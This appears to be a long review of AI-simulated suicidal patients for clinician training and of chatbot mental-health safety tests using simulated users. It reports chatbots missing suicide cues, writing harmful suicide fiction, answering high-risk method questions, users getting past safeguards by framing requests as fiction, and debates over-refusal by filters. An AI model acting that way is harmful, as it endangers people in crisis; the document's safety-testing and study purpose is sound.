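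Better general counselling should help in a suicide risk assessment, since patients are more likely to confide in someone who listens well. But a warm and attentive clinician can still forget to ask about a suicide plan. Feedback designed for general counselling could even discourage necessary questions. When the program repeatedly called for empathy towards the veteran, one participant with experience of addiction work disagreed, believing that the safety of his children should have come first. A program for suicide risk assessment would need feedback that checks whether the trainee asked about intent, past attempts and the other essential topics.

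### A classroom trial with one suicidal patient

The CARE program later included a suicidal patient. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) describes how 25 students used the program for five weeks in a graduate psychotherapy course. The students spoke aloud to patients played by a voice version of GPT-4o, in scenarios that a teaching assistant had checked.

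One patient was Katrina, a 24-year-old with depression. The model playing her was instructed to mention suicidal thoughts early, play them down with humour, and open up gradually if the student was patient and empathetic. Students can use such a patient to practise noticing when someone makes light of a serious risk.

However, the trial did not test whether talking to Katrina helped. A micro-randomised trial randomises each person many times instead of once at the start. After each practice session, the software randomly chose whether the student reflected on the whole session or on particular things they had said, and whether they did so with automatic feedback. Every session used a simulated patient, so the trial could compare only these four review activities. Louie and colleagues gave no separate results for Katrina.

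Students found the review most useful when they compared particular replies with the alternatives suggested in the feedback. They rated this 5.90 out of 7, compared with 4.61 for reflecting on the whole session without feedback. When they rewrote their replies, most combined their own words with the suggestion instead of copying it.

In the next session, though, the share of their messages that contained strong questions was about 13 percentage points lower than after the comparison activity. Louie and colleagues suggest that the students were trying approaches that the scoring software did not measure. This is possible because the course was advanced and the software scored only basic skills. The finding is also exploratory. The researchers made 12 comparisons of later skills and found two significant differences, both for the worse. A software fault had affected about half the sessions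 in which students were supposed to reflect on the whole conversation.

The practical lesson for teachers is to give students time to compare their replies with alternatives, and then to check separately whether the students are improving. This also applies to interviews with Katrina, but the trial does not show that this approach makes students better at assessing suicide risk.

### When confidence and skill diverge

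The four studies of confidence are less persuasive because trainees in the first CARE study could not judge their own skill accurately. The group that practised without feedback became more confident in its listening and questioning, by 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 7, while its use of empathy fell. On average, these trainees ranked 11.6 percentile points lower on confidence than on performance before the practice, and 5.7 points higher afterwards.

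The two groups' confidence changed by similar amounts, even though their use of empathy differed by 15 points. If the researchers had measured only confidence, they would have concluded that the feedback made no difference.

The weakest trainees overestimated themselves the most. This is partly a statistical effect, because anyone who does unusually badly on one test is likely to have a self-rating closer to the average. But the result still gives teachers a reason not to let trainees decide when they are ready to see suicidal patients.

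Greater confidence could do harm if skill does not rise with it. A trainee who felt sure of reading patients well might accept Martin's first denial and stop asking. But clinicians who avoid suicidal patients because they feel unprepared cannot help them. More willingness to treat these patients would therefore be a benefit if it lasted and the clinicians were competent. The studies measured willingness only minutes after the session, so they can't show whether anyone went on to accept more suicidal patients.

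### From the simulator to real patients

None of the seven studies followed trainees into their work with real patients. In five of them the exercise centred on suicidal thoughts, and of these only Holderried and colleagues' study examined what trainees asked. The two CARE studies compared skills in successive interviews, but both interviews were with simulated patients.

Assessing the quality of safety plans is a practical way to link training to patients' outcomes. Nobile and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 3,536 patients in which those who received safety planning had a 43% lower risk of suicidal behaviour. They also cite a study of 200 high-risk patients in which better plans were associated with fewer psychiatric admissions. Experts can check whether a plan is complete, specific and suited to the patient, so researchers could test whether practice with Sophie leads nurses to write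 better plans.

Nobile and colleagues did not assess the plans in their pilot study. They intend to do so in a randomised trial comparing standard training with the same training plus regular use of the simulator. They also intend to use several patients and look at suicide attempts and readmissions.

Showing an effect on suicide attempts would take a very large trial. Suppose 5% of patients attempt suicide during the study, and better training for their clinicians reduces this to 4%. The trial would need about 6,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need even more if each clinician treated many of the patients, because outcomes for patients with the same clinician are not fully independent. Most researchers could more realistically measure the quality of safety plans or of interviews with actors.

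### Old models and untested filter settings

The studies used GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since superseded. A newer model might play Sarah more convincingly or be less willing to discuss a suicide plan, so anyone repeating one of these exercises should test the simulated patient again first. The finding that feedback matters probably depends less on the model, although newer models may give better feedback. Some participants found CARE's feedback, which came from a small model based on Llama 2, repetitive or contradictory.

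At least one of the older models could talk about suicide openly enough for a clinician to practice much of a risk assessment. In Elyoseph and colleagues' sample interview, GPT-4o, playing the patient Sarah, named a suicide method and answered a question about past attempts. One interview does not show how reliably the model would do this.

None of the seven studies compared different filter settings. To test whether the setting affects learning, researchers could randomly assign students to practise with Martin under the default filter or a looser one. Each student would then interview an actor playing a different suicidal patient, and clinicians who did not know which filter the student had used would rate the interview. If the default filter rarely interrupted Martin, the two groups would probably do equally well. If it often removed his answer about suicidal thoughts, students in that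 group would get little practice at asking about intent and plans, and should do worse with the actor. Without such a trial, an operator can show that a filter interrupts the exercise, but not how much loosening it would help trainees.

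## Why do chatbot safety tests need models that play suicidal users?

About 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent while talking to ChatGPT, according to an OpenAI figure that Bentley, Belli and colleagues cite in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026). Developers need to know how a chatbot responds to such people before the public uses it, but they cannot ethically try an untested product on someone who is suicidal. They can have a language model play the suicidal user instead.

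Suppose that Martin is now a persona for testing a chatbot rather than training interviewers. He tells the chatbot late at night that he can't sleep, and a few messages later he adds that his daughter would manage without him. The testers score the chatbot on whether it notices the remark, asks Martin about suicide and helps him reach another person.

### Why a list of questions is not enough

A model playing a suicidal user can respond to the chatbot throughout a long conversation. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) rejects the simpler test of grading a chatbot's replies to a fixed set of alarming messages, because users may mention suicidal thoughts only in passing, after many turns, and a reply that is harmless once can do harm if the chatbot keeps repeating it. In a scripted conversation, the user's next line could not respond to what the chatbot had just written. People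 could play the users, but this is slow and expensive and raises its own ethical questions.

A language model playing a suicidal user can react to each of the chatbot's replies, and a developer can run hundreds of these conversations whenever the chatbot changes. Belli and colleagues put the cost of testing one company's chatbot at about $220.

### How VERA-MH works

VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) is an open-source test from Spring Health, a mental health company. So far it covers only suicidal ideation. It has four steps:

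1. **Personas.** Clinicians set the risk levels for 100 personas: 30 at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk, who serve as controls. Other traits, such as age, isolation and willingness to disclose, are assigned at random. Language models add details of each person's life, and clinicians check the result.
2. **Conversation.** A model plays each persona in two separate conversations with the chatbot, of up to 30 turns each.
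3. **Judging.** Another model reads each conversation and answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, about possible failures. It starts with the most serious.
4. **Rating.** The program calculates how often the chatbot received each rating.

The judge assesses whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks questions to confirm it, guides the user to human care, is supportive, and respects the limits of what an AI should do. It rates each as best practice, suboptimal with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant. If the chatbot answered Martin's remark about his daughter with tips for better sleep, the rating would be high potential for harm, because the chatbot failed to respond to a sign of risk.

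Unlike chatbot users, the first test personas wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, described their state of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues then told the model playing them to match each persona's way of writing and to end the conversation when the chatbot had nothing more to offer. Many personas now leave in apparent frustration.

### Agreement with clinicians

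Bentley and colleagues checked an earlier version of VERA-MH, with ten personas and 90 conversations. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 each played a third of the users. Six clinicians from Spring Health rated the chatbots' replies, with three reading each conversation.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the automatic judge and the clinicians' consensus. The higher figure does not mean the judge is better than the clinicians, because a majority verdict smooths out individual disagreements and is easier to match. Bentley and colleagues counted 0.70 or more as reliable agreement, but they warn that the test should not replace human oversight.

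These figures are little evidence of whether the personas were realistic, because the judge and the clinicians read the same transcripts. If safety training had made a simulated user mildly unhappy instead of suicidal, both could still agree perfectly that the chatbot had responded well to a mildly unhappy person. Bentley and colleagues therefore also asked the clinicians how realistic the users were, and how much risk and openness they showed. The results were mixed, both for realism and for how well the conversations reflected the intended risk and openness.

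Belli and colleagues doubt that anyone yet knows what to compare a simulated user with. Clinicians know how patients talk in therapy, but people tend to be more direct with chatbots.

### VERA-MH results so far

Belli and colleagues ran the current version on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4, all of which now have successors. They chart four percentages for each of the five dimensions, 20 per chatbot, and deliberately give no overall score. In the earlier validation study, 10 to 30% of chatbots' responses had high potential for harm, according to the newsletter article *How do we understand when AI chatbots fail* by epachesky, who read the range from a supplementary figure.

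Spring Health reports that its own chatbot scored 82 out of 100, higher than general-purpose chatbots. The company wrote the test, changed its chatbot after seeing earlier results and then tested it again. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but it makes the score a weak basis for comparison with competitors. Belli and colleagues warn that developers could tune a chatbot to the public set of personas or report only their best results. To rule this out, an independent body would have to verify the settings.

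### Vulnerabilities and aims in SIM-VAIL

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIM-VAIL, which varies the user's vulnerability and what they want from the chatbot, whereas VERA-MH varies how suicidal the user is. SIM-VAIL combines five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as having a belief confirmed, getting permission for something risky or playing down symptoms. One of the 30 resulting personas is a depressed user who plays down any suicidal thoughts and invites the chatbot to agree that no help is needed.

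Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each persona three times with each of nine chatbots, giving 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A judge model scored the chatbots from 1 to 10 on 13 mental health measures, including whether they enabled self-harm.

Concerning behaviour usually built up over several turns. A chatbot might sympathise with a depressed user who feels like a burden, then accept the user's reasons for avoiding people, making the withdrawal seem reasonable. A tester who read only one of these replies could mistake it for kindness. Grok 4 had the highest average score for concerning behaviour and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest.

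The personas had instructions to steer towards these harmful outcomes without revealing their aim. SIM-VAIL therefore measures how well chatbots resist this steering, and its scores do not estimate how often ordinary users come to harm.

For the journal version, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 doctors gave nearly 500 ratings of single exchanges between a simulated user and a chatbot. On average, they rated the users' realism 4.14 out of 5. Their safety ratings correlated only moderately with the judge's (0.49), but even less with one another's (0.41). Few of the doctors were known to be specialists, because 16 did not state their field and most of the others were general practitioners or general doctors.

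The doctors saw only one message from each user and did not know which persona had written it, so they could tell whether the message sounded human, but not whether the user was as unwell as the persona specified or had opened up too quickly.

### Teenagers who push back in SAFE-Teen

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots with simulated users aged 13 to 17. Twelve clinicians helped design the test, which has 106 basic scenarios covering suicide, self-harm, drug use, abuse, medical advice and attachment to the chatbot.

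The design isolates the effect of the user's behaviour. When a chatbot suggests that a teenager talk to a parent, for example, the program copies the conversation up to that point. The teenager accepts the suggestion in one copy and declines it in the other. Other copies vary how much the teenager reveals, or whether the teenager accepts a refusal. The researchers scored 32,555 conversations across these variants, with and without an instruction telling the chatbot that the user was a teenager.

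The instruction cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, but it hardly helped when the teenager only hinted at suicide risk. Chatbots still failed 52% of the time in those cases.

| | VERA-MH validation | SIM-VAIL | SAFE-Teen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model playing the user | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Conversations | 90 | 810 | 32,555 |
| Human check of the scores | Six clinicians rated all the conversations | 27 doctors rated 375 exchanges | Ten clinicians rated 30 conversations |
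| Main finding | The judge agreed closely with clinicians | Risk built up over several turns | Chatbots often missed indirect signs of suicide risk |

In SAFE-Teen, the judge matched the clinicians' majority on 91% of items, but this human check is weaker than it looks because most items were only about whether a safety rule applied to the conversation. The comparison of how well the chatbot had responded covered 58 items, with an alpha of 0.66.

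All three tests start each conversation from scratch, whereas real users may return to a chatbot for months. Another framework has chatbots act as therapists to simulated patients over several sessions. In its first use, six AI agents, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, treated 15 simulated patients with alcohol use disorder in 369 sessions. Some agents validated patients' delusions or failed to de-escalate a risk of suicide. Playing the patient is harder in this kind of test because the model has to remain the same person across sessions and change only for good reasons.

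### What a milder user does to the score

An experiment in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* shows how much a chatbot's score can depend on the user's wording. The researchers found 518 conversations in which a chatbot had written something clearly concerning. They had a model rewrite the user's preceding message so that the user was less certain of the harmful idea and more open to help. The same chatbot then answered both versions.

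The chatbots' replies to the milder messages were much less concerning, and the difference was far too consistent to be chance. The researchers wanted to show that users and chatbots influence each other, but safety training may soften a test persona's messages in a similar way. Testers would then have no original message for comparison, so they would credit the chatbot for a safe reply that was due to the milder message.

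The effect on a test's final score depends on how the persona fails. Suppose a test has 60 conversations at each level of risk, as VERA-MH does, and a chatbot responds harmfully to 30% of high-risk users, 15% of medium-risk users and 5% of low-risk users. These rates are invented.

| What happens to the high-risk personas | Harmful conversations | Score the testers see |
|---|---|---|
| All speak as written | 30 of 180 | 16.7% |
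| Half refuse the role, and the test drops them | 21 of 150 | 14.0% |
| All refuse the role, and the test drops them | 12 of 120 | 10.0% |
| All stay in the role but sound like low-risk users | 15 of 180 | 8.3% |

Softening the simulated user's suicidal statements distorts a safety test the most. It makes the chatbot appear twice as safe as it is, and because no data are missing, the test seems to have run perfectly.

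A persona that is vague about its suicidal thoughts can instead lower a chatbot's safety score. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a test by the company mpathic, in which 50 clinicians designed 300 role-plays. The six chatbots tested generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases, as the chatbots in SAFE-Teen also seem to. If safety training makes the model playing Martin hint at thoughts it should state plainly, a chatbot may miss them and score worse than it would if Martin spoke as intended. If Martin announces his suicidal thoughts in his first message, the test is easier than it should be.

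Agreeable personas also make a chatbot look safer than it is. In SAFE-Teen, when a teenager kept pressing after a refusal, failures to withhold help with substance misuse rose by 11.9 percentage points without the special instruction. When a teenager declined outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points. SimPatient's users noticed that its model tended to accept advice. Such a model would rarely expose these failures unless testers told it to resist. Simulated patients are also uniform, and 100 personas that react alike cover far fewer situations than 100 people.

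### How the teams chose models and handled refusals

Bentley and colleagues exclude a conversation from the chatbot's results if the model playing the user refuses the role at any point. The judge marks all five dimensions "not relevant" in such cases, which happened in one of the 90 conversations. Without this rule, a model that broke character might offer the chatbot a crisis line, the chatbot might offer one back, and the judge might score the exchange as safe.

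Under this rule, the totals don't distinguish a refusal by a high-risk persona from an uneventful chat with a control, because "not relevant" also covers users who show no sign of risk. A tenth of the personas are controls, so if much more than a tenth of the conversations are rated "not relevant", testers should read those conversations. Reporting refusals separately for each level of risk would be better still.

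Using three models to play the users was also a useful precaution. The study's abstract and methods do not explain the choice of those three or mention any filter settings. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that companies can change closed models without notice, and suggest training open-weight models to play the personas more faithfully.

Weilnhammer and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play the users, but they give no reason in their methods for choosing it and do not report how often it refused. Another of the judge's measures, "auditor failure", records when the simulated user behaves so strangely that the other scores are unreliable. This might catch a refusal but probably not a softened message. The supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* lists technical settings such as temperature, which controls randomness, but no filter settings.

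SIM-VAIL also limits its personas, which can express suicidal thoughts but must never ask for or describe methods or detailed plans. The researchers wanted any harm to come from the chatbot's own behaviour rather than from an obviously forbidden request. The limit probably makes refusals rarer too, but it means the test cannot show what a chatbot does when a suicidal user asks for a method.

Mock and colleagues describe their choice of model in the most detail. They tried seven models, then had four clinicians compare two of them, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 Mini, without knowing which had played the teenager. The clinicians rated Terra "very realistic" 7 times out of 12 and Mini 4 times out of 12, a small difference that could easily be chance. Terra won on realism, which the clinicians judged by looking for repetition, inconsistency and implausible disclosures. Nobody compared how openly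 the two models would speak about suicide.

The SAFE-Teen program checks for one kind of softening. When a scenario calls for the teenager to reveal something, hint at it or deny it, another model checks whether the teenager did so. If not, the model playing the teenager can try again up to three times. A tester could similarly check that Martin admitted to his suicidal thoughts when the persona required it.

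Mock and colleagues left 208 attempted conversations, about 0.6% of the total, unscored because of blocked, empty, cut-off or failed responses. Nearly half involved one chatbot, Qwen 3.8 Max, and eight of the 18 configurations had no unscored conversations. Since the same model played every teenager, most of the failures probably came from the chatbots under test. The paper doesn't give filter settings or a separate count of Terra's refusals.

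When a message is blocked, testers need to know whether the persona's filter or the chatbot's filter blocked it. If the filter on the persona's output stops Martin's message, the chatbot never receives it, and the test shows nothing about how the chatbot would respond. A block by the chatbot's own input filter is a finding about the product, because real users might be blocked in the same way. The three tests cannot fully capture such findings because they reach the chatbots through developers' interfaces, which lack some of the public apps' safeguards. VERA-MH, for example, does not account for pop-up messages or handovers to a human.

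None of the three papers reports whether chatbots score better when a related model plays the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result in SIM-VAIL, where it also played every user. In SAFE-Teen, an OpenAI model played the teenagers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest failure rate without the special instruction. This may well be coincidence, since Sonnet 4.5 also came first in mpathic's suicide test. Repeating part of each test with a different company's model as the user would test this. Aquilina and colleagues changed the model that played their distressed users, which shows that such a swap is practical.

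### Who reads the conversations

When students train with a simulated patient, they read and answer its messages live, and a student may be tired, recently bereaved or suicidal. In a safety test, two models exchange messages and a third scores them, so nobody reads a disturbing reply during the conversation. Researchers can therefore let the conversation continue even when the chatbot writes something that would make a teacher stop the class.

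People do read some of the conversations later. The six clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study each read about 45, many of them with suicidal users and some with harmful replies. They did this as part of their jobs, had access to their employer's mental health support and received a summary of the findings afterwards. The doctors in the SIM-VAIL study also read about self-harm, but for much less time. They typically rated 16 exchanges in about 22 minutes, and their instruction sheet mentions no support.

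Stored transcripts can also reach people outside the research. Some SAFE-Teen scenarios include disclosures of abuse or requests for suicide methods, so Mock and colleagues published their scoring rules and methods but withheld the full scenarios and transcripts.

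## What can go wrong when a model is allowed to voice suicidal thoughts?

Many of the risks of letting a model speak freely about suicide arise because it cannot distinguish a student from a person at risk. When a student nurse asks Martin, a simulated patient, about suicide, "Most nights, yes. I haven't told anyone that" is a useful answer. The same answer could harm a lonely man who comes across Martin on a companion app while thinking about his own death.

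### When a suicidal person meets the patient

Martin could harm a suicidal user by what he says or by not offering help. His account might make hopelessness sound reasonable, or make suicide feel like something he and the user share. Under his persona's instructions, the model must also stay in role and not offer crisis lines. If the man on the companion app wrote "Me too," a model that followed those instructions would reply as a fellow sufferer.

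Researchers cannot ethically expose suicidal people to a simulated patient like Martin to test the effects, so the evidence is indirect. Some of it comes from cases in which people died after talking with a chatbot that was playing a character. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) describes a suicidal teenager's last chat with a role-play chatbot, which did not recognize that the teenager was saying goodbye.

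NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. She had confided for months in ChatGPT, which played a therapist called Harry, in a conversation of nearly 1,800 pages. Her human therapist did not know she was suicidal. ChatGPT recommended a crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her mother believes the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people, but her parents chose not to sue.

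Harry was a therapist rather than a patient, so this death is only loosely relevant to Martin, but it suggests that someone can tell an invented character things that a person nearby needed to hear. Accounts like these do not establish that a chatbot caused a death. *Intelligent virtual agents in psychotherapy* (Rolvien, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a widely reported case in Belgium.

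There is also good evidence that talking about suicide is not dangerous in itself. The research on screening questions that Roux and colleagues reviewed supports this. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) also cites a review of nearly 50 years of studies, which found that treatments that addressed suicide directly worked better than those that avoided it.

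Withdrawing from the subject may also do harm. In Judd and colleagues' experiment, 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients who revealed a new risk factor with each message. As the risks accumulated, the open-source model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite the client to keep talking. These findings are a reason for chatbots to ask about suicide and listen to the answer, but they are a poor guide to what happens when the chatbot itself describes a wish to die.

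Making a model more willing to talk about suicide does not make it better at helping a suicidal user. *Risk and Refusal* suppressed the internal activity associated with refusals in two open-weight models, then gave them social media posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The models engaged with more of the posts, but their replies were not reliably safer and were sometimes riskier. A protocol developed with clinicians, which told the models how to respond, reduced both refusals and risky replies. An operator who has made a model more willing to discuss suicide so that it can play Martin should therefore not let the same model talk to the public without a protocol of this kind.

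### How public chatbots respond to suicidal users

An operator might hope the model will recognise a real crisis and drop the role. Tests of public chatbots, which have no role to drop, give some idea of how well models respond to a crisis. In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, published in TIME in October, Nix (2026) reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to resources.

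*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 25 models. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and a checklist for each of what a good reply should contain. Three language models marked the replies. With the criteria weighted by importance, the median model met 71.4% of them and the best model met 88.4%.

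| What the clinicians wanted | Median across models | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Recognition of the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Practical routes to help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step that the clinicians had specified for getting help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that the model offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them, though its reply was usually incomplete or generic.

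More worryingly, the models did hardly any better when the user was already acting on suicidal thoughts than when they were still planning. However, the conversations were simulated, and the scores are only weakly linked to clinicians' overall judgement of a reply.

Newer models have improved. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a test of 77 model variants in August 2026. The test included more than 50,000 conversations between these models and 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges scored 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about real conversations to make the simulated users more realistic.

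The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support more often than older models did. Transluce, which had special access, also compared the public apps with the developer interfaces and found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from their banners listing crisis resources. Someone who builds a simulator through a developer interface therefore starts with much the same model as the public uses, but probably without the banner.

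These results are for models that were free to help. A model with instructions to remain Martin whatever happens would presumably do worse.

### Fiction that may not be fiction

The newer models in Transluce's test were less careful when a user asked for help with a task. They helped with creative writing about suicide even when details in the conversation suggested the story was about the user. The few remaining cases in which they helped someone prepare for death also tended to involve writing, such as farewell notes to family.

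The models often combined help with harm. A reply might urge the user to seek support and then supply the troubling text anyway, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). A tester who checked only for a crisis line would pass such a reply. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that during the research a friend had shared suicide fiction that Claude had been writing for them. It included a prediction of how Schwettmann might react.

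A teacher asking for Martin and a suicidal user asking for such a story both describe an invented person and ask the model to put that person's suicidal thoughts into words. Some simulators let users create the patient themselves, as the professionals who tested Li and colleagues' system did. A suicidal user could give the patient their own age, job and family, and then read their own reasons for dying in the patient's voice.

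Someone could also use fiction, or a claim to be training clinicians, to get harmful instructions. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege that their son learned from ChatGPT itself that it would discuss suicide if he presented the subject as fiction writing. Google and OpenAI deny bereaved families' allegations about their chatbots, according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* (2026).

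A ban on all fiction about suicide would be a poor response, because novelists need to write about it and some people may write about their own suicidal thoughts to understand them. Transluce calls such writing a grey area, and half of the 14 behaviours it measured are exploratory ones whose effect on people in crisis is less well understood. Instructions for suicide are easier to judge, because a reader can follow them whether or not they appear in a story. The hardest cases for a simulator are texts that contain no dangerous information, where the only question is whether the person asking for them is all right.

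### Details the patient never needed

A model playing a character fills in whatever the persona leaves out. This makes Martin's job and marriage believable, but the model can also invent a suicide method. Martin's persona specifies only that he has considered a method, so if a trainee asks how he would do it, the model may choose one and add details to make the answer convincing.

Stapleton, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing Seeds Beyond Weeds*, saw this happen in an early simulated patient that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. When users asked the patient in crisis about plans and methods, it gave specific answers, some of which included details that weren't in its instructions. The researchers presented this as a useful feature, since trainees have to ask about plans and access to means.

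Trainees need to practise asking about a suicide method, but the simulated patient can give a very limited answer. Martin only needs to say that he has a method in mind and whether he has the means at home. A good trainee would then talk to him about making the home safer. Knowing the exact steps would not improve that conversation, and they are the details a suicidal reader could most easily use.

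Models have given out such information before. 404 Media's *chatgpt answered high risk questions about suicide new study finds* describes an August 2025 study in which ChatGPT directly answered high-risk questions about suicide 78% of the time. NPR reports that most companies have since tightened their safeguards so that chatbots no longer advise users on suicide methods. An operator who retrains an open-weight model to play Martin could undo some of those safeguards.

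This risk is easier to reduce than the others because the author can decide in advance how much Martin will say. A training patient needs to be able to say that a method exists, which takes only slightly more freedom than the personas in SIM-VAIL had.

### When the trainee is the one in distress

Suppose a student with a history of suicidal thoughts reads Martin's answer and types, "I felt like that last year, and lately it's come back." A supervisor would stop the exercise, but the model might treat the message as a clinician's attempt to build trust and reply, as Martin, that it is good to talk to someone who understands.

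The instructions for a simulated patient make this mistake more likely. Telling the model that the trainee is not the patient helps keep it in role, but may also lead it to discount what trainees say about themselves. Nothing marks the student's message as different, though it may be the only one in the interview that isn't part of the exercise.

*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) tests how models handle distress that appears among unrelated messages. In its script, a young person sends 25 messages asking for help with everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend about a weekend away. Some versions spread five signs of risk through the conversation, one per message, while another puts all five together near the end. Comparing these versions shows whether a model can connect scattered hints. The chatbots in SAFE-Teen often missed hints of suicide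 risk.

Safety filters may miss a distressed trainee too. One model in DistressBench gave no reply in 7.5% of conversations, which Rein and colleagues attribute to a filter that responds to the wrong signal. The model gave no reply in 34.2% of conversations where the user became increasingly agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. If the filter on a trainee's messages behaved like this, it would be poor at flagging trainees at risk, and an upset student would get no reply instead of help.

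A more sensitive alarm would go off by mistake when a competent trainee summarised Martin's answers. It would have to distinguish "you've wished you were dead" from "I've wished I were dead", and recognise when a trainee expresses the same wish less directly. Teachers can miss distress as well, and a student upset by a lecture or a textbook may go home without telling anyone. But an actor or a classmate can see a student start to cry, which a text-based simulator cannot.

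### Repeated exposure

A school that hires actors can afford only a few suicide interviews for each student, and the student has someone to talk to afterwards. A simulator doesn't limit the number of interviews, so a conscientious student could do ten alone in one evening and might finish distressed or numb. A teacher reading the transcripts might mistake numbness for composure.

Researchers take the risk of distress to the people who do this work seriously but have measured very little of it. Rein and colleagues note that the clinicians and counsellors who wrote and reviewed their conversations had sustained exposure to distressing material. They briefed these contributors beforehand, let them return any task without penalty and gave them access to support. Only people who had opted into adversarial work took part in the most intensive sessions, which ran to about 40 exchanges with a chatbot.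 Rein and colleagues do not report how the contributors felt afterwards.

These precautions show that researchers fear harm to trainees, but they don't show how often it happens. The contributors to DistressBench were also experienced professionals, who may cope better than students or may carry more painful memories. Instructors could learn a lot by asking students how they feel a day and a week after practising, and checking whether those who did more sessions feel worse.

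Using a simulator also spares actors the strain of playing a suicidal patient. An actor who plays Martin for 50 students has to perform his despair 50 times, and debriefing is partly meant to help the actor leave the role behind. A fair comparison would include the strain on actors as well as on students. It would also consider that many trainees will soon hear about suicide from real patients, with less control over when the conversation stops.

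### Confidence from a patient who always tells the truth in the end

Martin tells the truth to a trainee who asks well because his author wants a good interview to succeed. Real patients may hide the truth even from a skilled interviewer. Rottenberg, for example, kept her suicidal thoughts from her therapist. A trainee who has drawn the truth out of ten simulated patients may believe that skilful questions always reveal it, and so accept a real patient's denial too easily.

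The first CARE study gives some support to this worry, since trainees who practised without feedback felt more confident while their empathy declined. Rolvien and colleagues found misplaced confidence in a model's safety. Two psychotherapists each held 12 scripted conversations about suicide or substance use with an animated therapist that ran on GPT-4o, and both reported that it never gave risky or harmful information. Two other psychotherapists rated the same 24 conversations and found critical failures in seven, three of which contained highly critical replies.

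The study involved only four psychotherapists and a model that has since been superseded, so its rates don't mean much. The two raters also often disagreed about which conversations were worst. But the study suggests that experienced clinicians can finish a conversation without noticing problems that a colleague would see. Trainees are unlikely to judge their interviews with Martin more reliably.

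Professionals' opinions of a simulator are also weak evidence of whether it would leave trainees overconfident. The professionals in Li and colleagues' study rated SimAI above the other simulators for usefulness in clinical training, but they could judge only whether it felt like good practice.

Actors and multiple-choice exams can also create false confidence. A somewhat overconfident clinician who asks about suicide may still do more good than an anxious one who avoids it. The danger is greatest if a school treats success with simulated patients as proof that a trainee is ready to work unsupervised. Including a simulated patient who never discloses anything, however well the trainee asks, would at least teach trainees that a patient may keep denying suicidal thoughts even in a good interview.

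### The case against blanket filtering

Stapleton and colleagues argue that providers are wrong to treat text about suicide as harmful in itself. They would rather ask, "To whom is this content harmful and in what contexts?" A filter that blocks all talk of suicide stops a chatbot from encouraging someone to die, but it also blocks a suicidal character whose words could help a volunteer learn to support people.

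Early models tended to decline the patient role or answer vaguely. Stapleton and colleagues found a way around this, but they also object that a model that avoids the subject adds to the stigma around it, and that filters exclude suicidal people from designing tools for each other. The lead author, Logan Stapleton, has regular suicidal ideation and drew on that experience, as well as on clinical tools, to write the simulated patient. Stapleton and colleagues argue that companies see suicidal people mainly as people to protect and overlook what they could build.

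Later research makes the point about stigma more plausible. The analyses in *Risk and Refusal* suggest that models may use the same internal mechanism to turn away people who disclose suicidal thoughts as they do to reject harmful requests. Judd and colleagues warn that people who are turned away could feel rejected and stop seeking help.

Stapleton and colleagues borrow a distinction between harms that a user seeks and harms that a user does not. A teacher creating a suicidal patient expects disturbing text, but someone asking for a recipe does not. The researchers conclude that looser filters are better than perfect ones, as long as ordinary users don't run into harmful text by accident. They also propose that companies could license models with different filters, including a version of ChatGPT that allows talk of suicide.

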